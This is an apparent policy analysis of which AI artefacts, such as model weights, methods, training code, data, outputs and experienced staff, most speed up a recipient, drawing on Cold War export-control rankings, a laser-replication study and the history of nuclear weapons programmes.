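# Which AI artefacts to restrict: ranking them by how much they speed up a recipient

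## What is being ranked, and what counts as speeding up a recipient?

A company that trains a large AI model ends up with the model, the training data, the software that ran the training, notes on which techniques worked and which failed, the model's daily answers to customers, and employees who remember how they got it all to run. Any of these can reach someone else. The company may publish or sell some of these, a rival may hire the employees or imitate the product, and a thief may take the files. The recipient can often then do or build something sooner than they otherwise could.

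Speeding up a recipient is usually harmless, and it is a large part of how science and industry progress. It becomes a policy problem when it brings the recipient closer to something dangerous, such as a model that can break into computer networks or help a novice make a weapon. Governments and developers then want to withhold some artefacts. They can't withhold everything without hampering ordinary research, so they need to know which artefacts help a recipient most. One way to find out is to ask how much time each would save.

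In this report, an artefact is anything produced in AI development that can pass to another party, including what staff know. The term follows Shevlane (2023), *The artefacts of intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. The thesis uses "artefact" to mean a tool or machine, as opposed to information, and treats an AI model as both, because it is a list of numbers that anyone can copy like a text and, on the right computer, a machine that does work. Computer scientists use the word more broadly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) applies it to any persistent object that the software behind an AI system produces, consumes or manipulates. That definition is still too narrow for a ranking, because an engineer who changes jobs takes along knowledge that isn't recorded in any file.

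### From raw data to a running model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Making one takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the time to run them. Compute isn't an artefact in this sense because it comes from chip makers and cloud providers. But a recipient without it can do little with most of the artefacts ranked below.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a model begins with data. Developers and data workers collect vast numbers of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and convert the rest into a format that a model can learn from. This produces a cleaned dataset and smaller files such as the tokenizer, which sets how the software splits text into units.

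Researchers also have to choose how to connect the parts of the model, how to mix the data, and how large a model to train with the compute they have. This work leaves papers or, where the company keeps its methods private, internal documents and experiment records. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the valuable part "algorithmic insights", meaning novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Engineers then write the chosen methods into training software, which leaves code and configuration files.

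Then comes the main training run, or pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Whenever the model makes a mistake on a training example, the software adjusts the weights slightly. This goes on for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. The base model is essentially the final list of weights. For the top open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the size of this list at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The run also produces logs, and the people who ran it learn a good deal about what goes wrong.

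Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on smaller, more specific sets of examples, and they reward good answers and penalise bad ones. This takes less compute than pre-training but much more human labour. Developers end up with a second, more useful set of weights, plus the examples and ratings used to produce them.

Last, the developer runs the model for users. It adds filters, an interface and often "scaffolding", extra software that lets a model plan and use tools. Many customers connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers and only the outputs leave. GPT-3 was already producing 4.5 billion words a day in March 2021, according to Shevlane. Outputs matter for a ranking because another developer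 can train a model on them, a technique called distillation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that assembling the resources to build a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so artefacts that let a developer skip some of that work are valuable. Developers routinely reuse them. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced what went into OLMo 3, a family of fully open models, and found 681 artefacts, including datasets, websites, standard tests and other models. The count excludes reused architectures and training code, so the true total is higher.

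### Time saved

The measure itself is a subtraction:

> time saved = T(without) − T(with)

T(without) is the time a recipient would need to reach a stated capability by the best route available without the artefact. T(with) is the time it needs once it has the artefact, including the time to find hardware, install things and learn to use them.

The same artefact can save different recipients very different amounts of time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the artefact is a set of weights, and the capability is running a model that finds software flaws to some agreed standard. A rich laboratory that would need 18 months to train such a model, and one month to get the copy working, saves 17 months. A competitor three months away from finishing its own model saves two. A hobbyist whose computer cannot run the model gains nothing, because they would never have the capability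 with or without the weights. A small group that can rent servers, but could never train a model on that scale, goes from never having the capability to having it in one month. Subtraction gives no finite number in this case, and a figure for months saved would leave out the fact that the weights put the capability within the group's reach for the first time.

If the capability is instead training a better model than the one copied, the rich laboratory might save a few weeks, and the small group would still never manage it. So a claim like "weights matter more than papers" is neither true nor false until someone names the artefact, the recipient and the capability. People who leave one of these out of a ranking have usually assumed it without saying so, and two people who disagree about open release may have different recipients in mind.

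Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) make a similar point from a policy perspective in *Position Paper*. They break any decision about access to a model into which part of the model is offered, what the recipient may do with it, and which group gets it. They criticise earlier research for concentrating on access for the general public and neglecting governments, outside auditors and a company's own staff.

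A ranking also needs a date, because T(without) keeps shrinking. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once someone has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves and knowledge spreads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a recipient who waits two years needs an eighth of the compute. The estimate is an average over a decade of models and doesn't measure the effect of any single technique. The same researchers note that some insights keep their value for weeks and others for years, depending on how soon a better technique replaces them or somebody else finds them independently.

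A substitute is another artefact or route that would give the recipient an adequate version of the same capability. A good substitute lowers T(without) towards T(with). For example, Microsoft released most of DialoGPT, a chatbot modelled on GPT-2, but withheld the code that retrieves its answers, out of concern about offensive replies. Shevlane recounts that users could find substitute versions of that code online, so withholding it would have delayed a determined user very little.

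Absorptive capacity is the recipient's ability to use what it obtains, given its skills, equipment and organisation. T(with) depends on this ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't use the term, but they write that a training recipe helps only an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, although an actor without them might still sell the recipe to one that has them.

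Marginal risk is the risk an artefact adds beyond what recipients could already do with existing substitutes. It differs from time saved because it also depends on what the recipient is building. An artefact that saves someone a year in building a better translation service can add almost no risk, while one that saves a week in building something lethal could add a great deal.

Real values for T(without) and T(with) are much harder to obtain than invented ones. Forecasters have tried to calculate them, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chose not to and considered only how an organisation might protect an insight it has already judged sensitive.

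### Products, designs and know-how

Artefacts save time in different ways. Some are finished products that confer the capability directly. A recipient with a set of weights, the code to run them and suitable hardware has a working model and doesn't need to understand how it was made. Other artefacts, such as a paper or a description of an architecture, contain design information, which is written or drawn knowledge of what to build. The recipient still has to build it, but can skip much of the search for a design that works.

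Tacit know-how is the practical skill that makes an attempt to build something succeed. People acquire it by doing the work or by working beside someone who has done it, and they find it hard to write down. In AI, it would include the ability to tell which warning signs in a training run call for stopping it and which will pass. American officials ranked the mechanisms of technology transfer along related lines during the Cold War.

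| Artefact | Form in which it travels | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Files, about a terabyte for the top open models | A finished product, given hardware and code to run it |
| Methods | Papers, internal documents, conversation | Design information |
| Training code | Code and configuration files | Design information that a computer can execute, with some know-how built in |
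| Data | Files | Material for training |
| Outputs | Text and other answers sent to users | Finished answers, and material for training |
| Experienced staff | People | Tacit know-how, and whatever designs they remember |

Data and outputs fit this scheme least well because they are neither a plan nor a working machine. They resemble refined material that someone else has paid to prepare.

The boundaries also blur because one piece of knowledge can exist in several forms at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe, which may sit in the code, in internal documentation and in the memories of the people who developed it. Size is also a poor guide to value. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, is conceptually compact, and the experts the RAND team consulted thought an insight of that kind could leak through a casual conversation.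 A bespoke training pipeline, by contrast, may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much to pass on by talking.

### Using a model and producing the next one

"Reaching a dangerous capability" can mean obtaining a model that has it or becoming able to make such models, and a recipient needs different help for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that possessing a weights file gives immediate, deployable capability, whereas an algorithmic insight gives a "generative advantage" that a capable developer can apply to successive generations of models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had already made a similar distinction when classifying what developers release, separating access to the model itself from the components that help others replicate it, such as the technical paper, training code and configuration settings.

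GPT-3 shows how the ranking can differ between using a model and producing one. When OpenAI announced the model in 2020, it kept the weights private and offered access through an API, but it published the paper describing the model and related papers on "scaling laws", which measure how performance improves with more data, compute and weights. Anyone with the weights, and servers to run them on, could have generated text the same day. The papers alone did not provide a model, but they gave good evidence that building a bigger one would be worthwhile, and Shevlane records that several Chinese research groups went on to build models like GPT-3. The weights therefore rank far above the papers for use, but the papers probably rank higher for production, at least for a group that could raise the roughly $5 million that the compute was then thought to cost.

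Connor Leahy, a critic of the publication, said 99.9% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when the paper came out. That figure is more rhetoric than measurement. The groups that followed had also seen GPT-3 working, and a public demonstration can persuade people to invest with or without a paper. OpenAI could closely supervise what customers did with the model but had no control over the ideas.

One reason the weights help less with production is that they are hard to interpret. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artefacts, such as training scripts, from "trained" ones, such as weights. An engineer can read a script and work out what it does, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour from inspecting its weights alone. Someone who has the weights can therefore run the model without learning much about how to make another.

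The separation is still far from complete. Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. A working model can also be used to make other models. Hong and colleagues list 13 ways in which one artefact feeds into another. In ten of them the source is a model, which writes training examples, labels or filters data, grades a newer model's answers, or supplies its starting weights. A recipient who obtains weights to use them therefore also gets some help with production, and how much depends on what else that recipient has.

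## How did earlier controls rank technology by the help it gave?

Long before language models existed, governments had to distinguish between owning a product and being able to make the next one. In the years of détente after 1969, the United States and its allies approved the sale of car and semiconductor plants to the Soviet Union, and American companies sold it advanced machine tools and computers, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987). A semiconductor plant can help a buyer for longer than a computer, which eventually wears out, because the plant keeps producing chips and the people who run it may learn enough to build a better one.

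The Pentagon asked its advisory body, the Defense Science Board, to work out what the United States should stop exporting. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments, chaired the board's task force, and its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually goes by his name. The report explicitly ranks ways to pass on technology by how much each one helps the recipient.

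Bucy's group thought officials were focusing on the wrong things. The Commerce Department's export office was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day, 20 to 25 of them for Communist countries, and it seemed to examine a routine product sale as closely as a contract to teach a manufacturing process. The group believed that "design and manufacturing know-how", or "the detail of how to do things", raised a country's capability, and that every other consideration was secondary. This is broader than tacit know-how, because it includes detailed written instructions as well as skill that only a practitioner can teach.

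### Seventeen ways to pass on a technology

Four subcommittees covered airframes, jet engines, instrumentation and solid-state devices (semiconductors). Most of their members were senior people from companies in those industries, including Gordon Moore of Intel, and a few came from the Defense Department. Each subcommittee studied its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, judged what the Communist countries could already do, and graded the ways a firm might transfer technology abroad. The task force combined the grades in a chart of 17 transfer mechanisms.

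| Effectiveness | Mechanisms, most effective first |
|---|---|
| High ("tight control") | Turnkey factories; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with ongoing contact; training in high-technology areas |
| Effective | Processing equipment with know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how |
| Moderate | Documented proposals; processing equipment without know-how; commercial visits |
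| Low ("decontrol") | Licences without know-how; products sold without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

A turnkey factory is a plant that the supplier builds, equips and hands over ready to run. All four subcommittees gave the top grade to turnkey factories and the next three mechanisms on the list, and the bottom grade to the last five. Engineering documents came seventh, below training and just above consulting.

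Licences appear second, ninth and thirteenth in the table. A bare patent licence gives a company only the right to make or sell something. The Defense Science Board members noted that companies often worked out a process themselves and signed such a licence only after the patent holder noticed and demanded one. A licence that came with months of instruction gave a company much more help. The members concluded that the name of a deal was a poor guide to its effect, and that officials should look at how much know-how went with it.

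The order depends on how active the supplier is. In an active relationship, the recipient asks a specific question, applies the answer, runs into a new problem and asks again, usually for several years, until it can do the work alone. A recipient with only a brochure can't ask these questions. The subcommittees also saw little value in reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how its maker built it), because they found that it rarely revealed current design and manufacturing methods.

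Passive sources still gave some help by showing a recipient which approaches had succeeded. The recipient could then concentrate its resources on those, much as the GPT-3 papers pointed other laboratories towards bigger models. But it had to develop and practise the technology itself, and how long that took depended on its resources.

The Defense Science Board group said that active transfer works only if the recipient has a clear goal with enough money behind it, competent people who will apply the technology themselves, and an industrial base that can supply parts, instruments and machinery. It believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all of this. Its ranking therefore describes help to an industrialised state. A small group with no engineers might get far more from a finished product than from any amount of training, but the Pentagon was not considering that sort of recipient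 in 1976.

### Keystone equipment

"Keystone" equipment, one of the report's best ideas, fits badly into its own chart. A keystone machine completes a production line and lets the owner use the line fully. Suppose a line needs ten machines, and the recipient already has nine of them, all general-purpose tools. The factory can't produce anything without the tenth. That machine alone would teach the buyer little about designing the product, but it might give a country with the rest of the line its only quick route to volume production. The group thought computer-controlled manufacturing and testing equipment often filled this role, because it was precise and a factory could adapt it to many products.

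The task force named three categories of export that most needed control: keystone equipment, detailed design and manufacturing instructions, and products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance information. Yet processing equipment without know-how ranks only eleventh in the chart. This mismatch arises because each mechanism has a fixed place in the chart, while the value of a keystone machine depends on what the buyer already owns. Any single ordering of AI artefacts will have the same problem.

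### What a product does and what it teaches

Product sales came fourteenth out of 17, but the Defense Science Board group still wanted officials to keep restricting products of direct military significance. It wanted them to judge a product by its "intrinsic utility", meaning what the buyer could do with it. The chart instead ranks transfers by how much the recipient learns about making such products, so the sale of a missile would rank low even though it would be dangerous.

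Model weights partly resemble a product in this sense, and on the 1976 reasoning they would call for a judgement about what the model can do. But a recipient can copy a weights file as often as it likes and pass the copies on, whereas supplying Moscow with a second computer took another sale.

Buyers also sometimes learned more from a product than its place in the chart implies. The group acknowledged that merely having large computers would train Soviet programmers and technicians, and give managers practice in running big, complex systems. They could later use this experience for military purposes, whatever the buyer had promised.

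Under the rules of the time, buyers had to sign statements about what they would use a product for, and some accepted "safeguards". For small and medium-sized computers, this meant an occasional visit from the seller's representative. For large ones, the seller might have to keep staff on site and report monthly on how the customer used the machine. The group had little faith in these measures, partly because they relied on sellers to report their own customers. It rejected such conditions altogether for know-how, because an inspector can check on a computer, but nobody can take back knowledge of a process once people have learned it, and they can build on it for years.

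### Revolutionary and evolutionary advances

The chart helped officials decide which deals to examine. Under the Defense Science Board rule, the government should then refuse an export that would be a revolutionary advance for the receiving country, and could approve one that would be only evolutionary. Evolutionary advances are small improvements made in the normal practice of a technology. Revolutionary advances are jumps whose basic concept departs from current practice, and they may take a country to a level it would not have reached by small steps even after many years.

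The purpose was to protect lead time, the head start that the United States had over its adversaries. To judge it, officials had to consider both where the recipient stood and how fast it was moving. The report distinguishes three speeds:

- On the "slow advance path" is a country with limited infrastructure, technology and research, and no active help from more developed countries.
- The "nominal gain path" is the pace that a country with adequate infrastructure, a reasonable technology base and research support comparable to America's can keep up without imported technology.
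- On the "teaching path" is a country that has adequate infrastructure and a reasonable base, and is also receiving active help.

This is close to the subtraction in the previous section. T(without) is the time the recipient would take to reach a given level on one of the first two paths, and T(with) is the time it would take on the teaching path. The task force graphed the paths without numbering the axes, so a reader can see that teaching speeds a country up but not by how much.

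When both countries were on the same evolutionary track, the gap would narrow whatever Washington did. The leader had to find each improvement for itself, while the follower could combine its own efforts with what leaked out as the technology spread. Controls could only delay this, so officials were to weigh what the recipient would gain at once against what it would eventually achieve anyway. Revolutionary gains were easier to protect because few people understood the breakthrough in its early days, those who did knew it was valuable, and a recipient might need to build up a new kind of experience before it could use it. For these gains, the group wanted officials to withhold every key element.

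However, if a long run of small improvements had put the United States far enough ahead, handing them all over at once would advance the recipient as much as a breakthrough would. "Revolutionary" therefore described the size of the recipient's jump as well as the novelty of the invention, and whether a machine qualified could depend on who bought it. The group did not say how large the jump had to be.

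### How much weight the ranking can bear

The Defense Science Board members called their ranking "obviously arbitrary" but expected it to be useful so long as nobody treated it as "rigorously quantitative". They were impressed that four subcommittees from quite different industries had agreed so closely. The agreement is some evidence for the ranking, because the industries differed in where their critical knowledge lay. For jet engines it was in design and development, and for semiconductors in manufacturing, while the airframe and instrument makers stressed the "corporate memory" of experienced teams. All four subcommittees still put teaching near the top and trade shows at the bottom.

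Still, the report is a survey of expert opinion and doesn't measure how long any recipient took to master anything, with or without help. Most of the experts came from companies that stood to gain from one of their recommendations, quicker approval of product sales. Their advice on licences and joint ventures is harder to explain by self-interest, since it would also have closed off business. But a firm might have welcomed that if it feared its rivals would sell know-how the whole industry shared. The subcommittees found that in three of the four industries, some companies were already selling knowledge that others treated as secret.

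The ranking also leaves out theft. The task force looked only at the mechanisms that industrial firms encountered in their dealings abroad, so every row assumes a willing supplier. A decade later, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987) that espionage accounted for a high proportion of the Soviet Union's successful and significant acquisitions. The logic of the chart suggests that stolen drawings, which come without anyone to explain them, are worth less than the same drawings with a teacher. The subcommittees had no reason to test this, and the history of weapons programmes offers better evidence.

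### From a ranking to an 800-page list

US Defense Secretary Harold Brown soon took up the idea, issuing an interim policy on technology exports in 1977, and Congress wrote the approach into the Export Administration Act of 1979. *Regulation of Critical Technologies under the Export Administration Act of 1979* (Overly, 1985) traces the change. The Act called for "special emphasis" on controlling technology, along with goods that contributed significantly to its transfer, and it defined technology as information and know-how, "but not the goods themselves". The national security test was otherwise much the same as in the law it replaced.

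Congress also told the Defense Department to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List and indicated that the list should become the basis of the department's export controls. Consultants did part of the work of fitting the list into the licensing system. *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process*, a report for the department by Van Atta, Gandle and Cauley, compared five ways of dividing up the reviews. Under the existing arrangement, one deputy director received every application and chose which of the armed services, if any, should see it. The Act had set time limits, his office was overloaded, and the services worried that they were missing cases. The consultants assumed that no extra staff would be available, so a ranking would have helped officials decide where to concentrate.

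By 1987 the full list was a classified document of 800 pages that set no priorities among its entries, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* (1987). Its compilers knew little in detail about what the Soviet Union needed or could already do, and nothing had required them to consider whether an item was available elsewhere or whether anyone could enforce a control on it. The panel thought the list was a useful reference document that officials were misusing as a control list. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, a contemporary article in the *MRS Bulletin*, described it more harshly as "an ever-growing list of virtually every high technology known".

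The licensing system as a whole was just as unfocused. Of the 1,618 processed applications the National Academies panel sampled, 90% were for exports to non-Communist countries, and two-thirds were for items of so little military importance that America's allies could ship them to China without consulting one another. For exports within the non-Communist world, officials took about as long over the least sensitive goods as over the most sensitive. "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs," one US customs officer abroad told the panel. About 40% of American manufactured exports in 1985 needed some form of specific government licence, roughly the situation Bucy's group had complained about nine years earlier.

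Part of the explanation is that officials had reasons to add an item and few to remove one. Congress had ordered the Commerce Department to lift controls on goods that the Soviet Union could make for itself or buy freely elsewhere, which would have meant checking for substitutes. The office responsible completed 20 such assessments of existing controls. Only three had led even to a preliminary decision to lift them, because the Defense Department read the criteria narrowly and could delay a finding indefinitely.

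But the panel also said that the criteria, despite their "strong theoretical appeal", had proved extremely difficult to apply because well-informed people disagreed about what was "critical", "revolutionary" or "keystone". The panel tried to devise better general criteria but gave up. It recommended shorter lists, advice from technical specialists, and closer coordination with allies through CoCom, the committee in which most NATO countries and Japan agreed on common export controls.

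The mechanisms at the top of Bucy's chart are among the hardest to police, because know-how can pass in conversation without going through customs. American rules already counted it as an export if a foreigner inspected equipment in the United States or discussed technical data with an American, and companies struggled to tell what was allowed. Some allied governments had no legal power over intangible information at all. The National Academies panel concluded that broader controls on technical data would add too little security to justify the damage to research and trade, and that secrecy classification remained the best tool for the few things that needed protection. If a mechanism ranks high for the help it gives, that is a reason to want to control it, but it doesn't show that control will work or do more good than harm.

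Consultants to the panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9 billion a year, mostly in lost sales to other Western countries. The panel treated the figure as a rough guide and did not base its findings on it.

Estimates of the benefits were even less reliable. The only major attempt to calculate them was a 1985 study for the Defense Department, which the National Academies panel reviewed. Military and technical experts selected 79 important cases from about 2,000 applications, most of them rejected requests to export directly to the Soviet bloc. They estimated that approving those 79 would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years. The panel took the small number of cases as a sign that most of the benefit of controls came from a narrow range of technologies. It had much less confidence in the dollar figures, because the experts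 had not asked whether the Soviet Union could get the same technology elsewhere or was capable of using it. They had also assumed that refusing a licence would permanently prevent the Soviet Union from getting the technology.

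## How far did designs take those who lacked practical know-how?

The Defense Science Board ranked teaching above engineering documents without testing what a recipient could do with documents alone. The sociologist Harry Collins had already studied how British physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, and he met nobody who had managed it from written sources (*The TEA Set*, 1974). The history of nuclear weapons is a harder test, because the stakes were higher and some recipients had the resources of a state.

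### Copying a laser

The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. It was fairly small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, much of that for items any laser laboratory already owned. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

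By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Collins found them by asking each one to name others. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but found no more laboratories. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

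Several groups had tried to build a laser from papers and internal reports, and all had failed. The groups that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who came from one. Even after a visit, people often built a laser that didn't work and had to phone or go back. One group outside the sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

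The people with working lasers did not know which features mattered. Collins gave an example years later in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The lead between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, but the circuit diagram, though correct, did not give its length. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited another laboratory would build an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

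Know-how could also mean knowing what was unnecessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. The laboratory that struggled with the machining needed only to be told that rough electrodes would do. Collins estimated that cooperation among the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, which is one of the few direct estimates of time saved in the literature on tacit know-how.

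That sentence would have fitted easily into a paper, so some of what the laboratories lacked could easily have been written down but wasn't. Some of it was left out on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the work, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories that welcomed visitors would answer questions but volunteer nothing, and a visitor who didn't know what mattered would not know what to ask. This matters to a developer deciding what to protect, because a fact that nobody has bothered to record could leak in a single email, unlike a skill that nobody can put into words, which stays with the people who have it.

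Collins acknowledged limits to his result. A much fuller article had recently appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American university was trying to build a laser from it. Its first step had been to telephone the article's authors, and Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the device without reading anything. A French laboratory and the leading British one had been no more than six months behind Origin with a more advanced version, so papers and visits together could hardly have saved groups that strong more than about six months.

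Such delays can last much longer. Russian scientists measured a property of sapphire some 20 years before Western scientists managed to repeat the measurement in 1999, after years of effort. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributed at least part of the delay to tacit know-how that had not reached the Western scientists.

### Could people forget how to make the bomb?

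The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the know-how would die out. People might still have the drawings, but they would have to reinvent the weapons rather than copy them. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* and suggested that a gap of two generations might be enough. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit know-how as one of several things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

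They based part of their case on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that produced the first atomic bombs. In The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected producing the plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

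The two sociologists also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models only approximated reality, and that good judgement came from years of working beside experienced colleagues and seeing tests. Designers who wanted to go on testing had a motive to say this, but MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that neither the minority who favoured a test ban nor the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their models, denied it.

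The rest of the case, the record of how the bomb spread, is less clear-cut. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, every country that followed the United States had succeeded in its first test. If practical experience were indispensable, many of those tests should have failed. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had the worst early record. It deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and its first two tests were embarrassing failures. The two sociologists accept that the foreign successes count against a strong version of their claim, and point instead to the time and labour each programme needed.

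### Stolen documents and remembered experience

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the American plutonium bomb of 1945, but they started with nearly opposite kinds of help.

The Soviet team had documents from the Manhattan Project, but nobody from the project joined it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, had passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the bomb, which were only part of the material it obtained. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who after the war joined the intelligence department handling this material. He said he found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them American.

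Britain had fewer documents, but more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. Under the agreement with the Americans, they left their written records behind, and they compiled a manual from memory when they got home. Fuchs was especially useful because he had removed papers and memorised a great deal for his Soviet contacts.

| Programme | Start to first test | Help from an earlier programme |
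|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Detailed stolen design, no experienced staff |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | Experienced staff, a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | about 1955–1964 | Soviet plant designs and training, little on the weapon itself |

These dates come from MacKenzie and Spinardi and are approximate. Every later programme took longer than the original, including the two that tried to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 staff and eventually needed many times more. He later said that his scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. In 1944, British planners imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. By then the British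 team had also changed the design, because it did not trust the original to be safe in an aircraft.

The Soviet programme took four years and the American one about three, but this does not show that the stolen documents saved no time. T(without) is the time a Soviet programme would have taken without the documents, and there was never such a programme. Khariton's testimony is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the leader of a national project has a strong motive to stress how much his own people did.

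The documents probably helped most with deciding which approaches to pursue. The Americans had pursued several at once because they didn't know which would work. The Soviet team could safely pursue fewer and concentrate first on plutonium. But some of the evidence for those choices was public. The Smyth Report, the US government's public account of the project, had disclosed in 1945 that the Americans had produced both plutonium and enriched uranium, and the bombing of Nagasaki had shown that a plutonium bomb worked. An estimate of the time saved by espionage has to leave out whatever the Soviet Union could have learned from public sources.

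Britain, which had the experienced people, took a year longer than the country that had the drawings, but I wouldn't put much weight on that as evidence for or against the value of know-how.

Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium and its departments obstructed the release of skilled staff. The British scientists also lost time repeating experiments because they had left the detailed results at Los Alamos.

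### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began an experiment that came closer to isolating the value of a secret design. It hired physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to use open sources to design a nuclear weapon that would give a small nation some military influence. American officials were worried at the time about which country would be next to get the bomb, the "Nth country".

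The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has compiled what is publicly known about the Nth Country Experiment. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The participants could use published literature and ask for unclassified computing and other technical support. Livermore's managers evidently took tacit know-how seriously, because the participants and the supervising committee communicated only in writing so that facial expressions couldn't give hints.

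Livermore expected the experiment to last a year, but it took almost three years and about three person-years of work. The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it had more potential for further weapons development and partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that the government of an Nth country might care more about quick results.

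Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, argued that nobody outside the classified world could tell how good the design was. The government had blacked out most of the report, and the surviving fragments of the reviewers' critique were unflattering. Livermore's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The main evidence in the design's favour was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The Nuclear Museum adds that the physicists inferred their success partly from how their audiences reacted at briefings.

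Documents released since then provide further evidence that the experiment succeeded, but they don't settle the question. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told audiences that it had succeeded, and a 1967 State Department notice described the result as a workable design. The details behind that assessment are still secret, and nobody built the device.

If the official verdict is right, three capable physicists produced a credible design in about three years without secret documents. Such documents could therefore have saved a similar team at most about three years of design work, minus the time spent understanding and checking them. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it, and placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also had two decades of publications to draw on and, unlike the scientists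 at Los Alamos, knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

The experiment did not test production. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. According to a cost estimate in the report, the facilities for producing plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including the pay of several hundred people. Wellerstein considered the gap between a paper design and a finished weapon too obvious to argue about. Frank told his audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

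The experiment and the laser study are compatible. Collins studied whether laboratories could get a device to work, and most of his examples of failure come from the workshop. The Livermore physicists only had to produce a design, so they never had to build it and find out what their drawings had left out.

### When a design saves no time at all

A design can be valuable and still not bring a programme's end date forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country needs three years for the design and five years to produce the material, that it works on both at once, and that it then needs a year to put everything together:

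> total time = max(design, material) + assembly = max(3, 5) + 1 = 6 years

A stolen design cuts the design time to zero but leaves the total at six years, because the country still has to wait for the material. If the country can buy the material, the stolen design cuts the total from four years to one.

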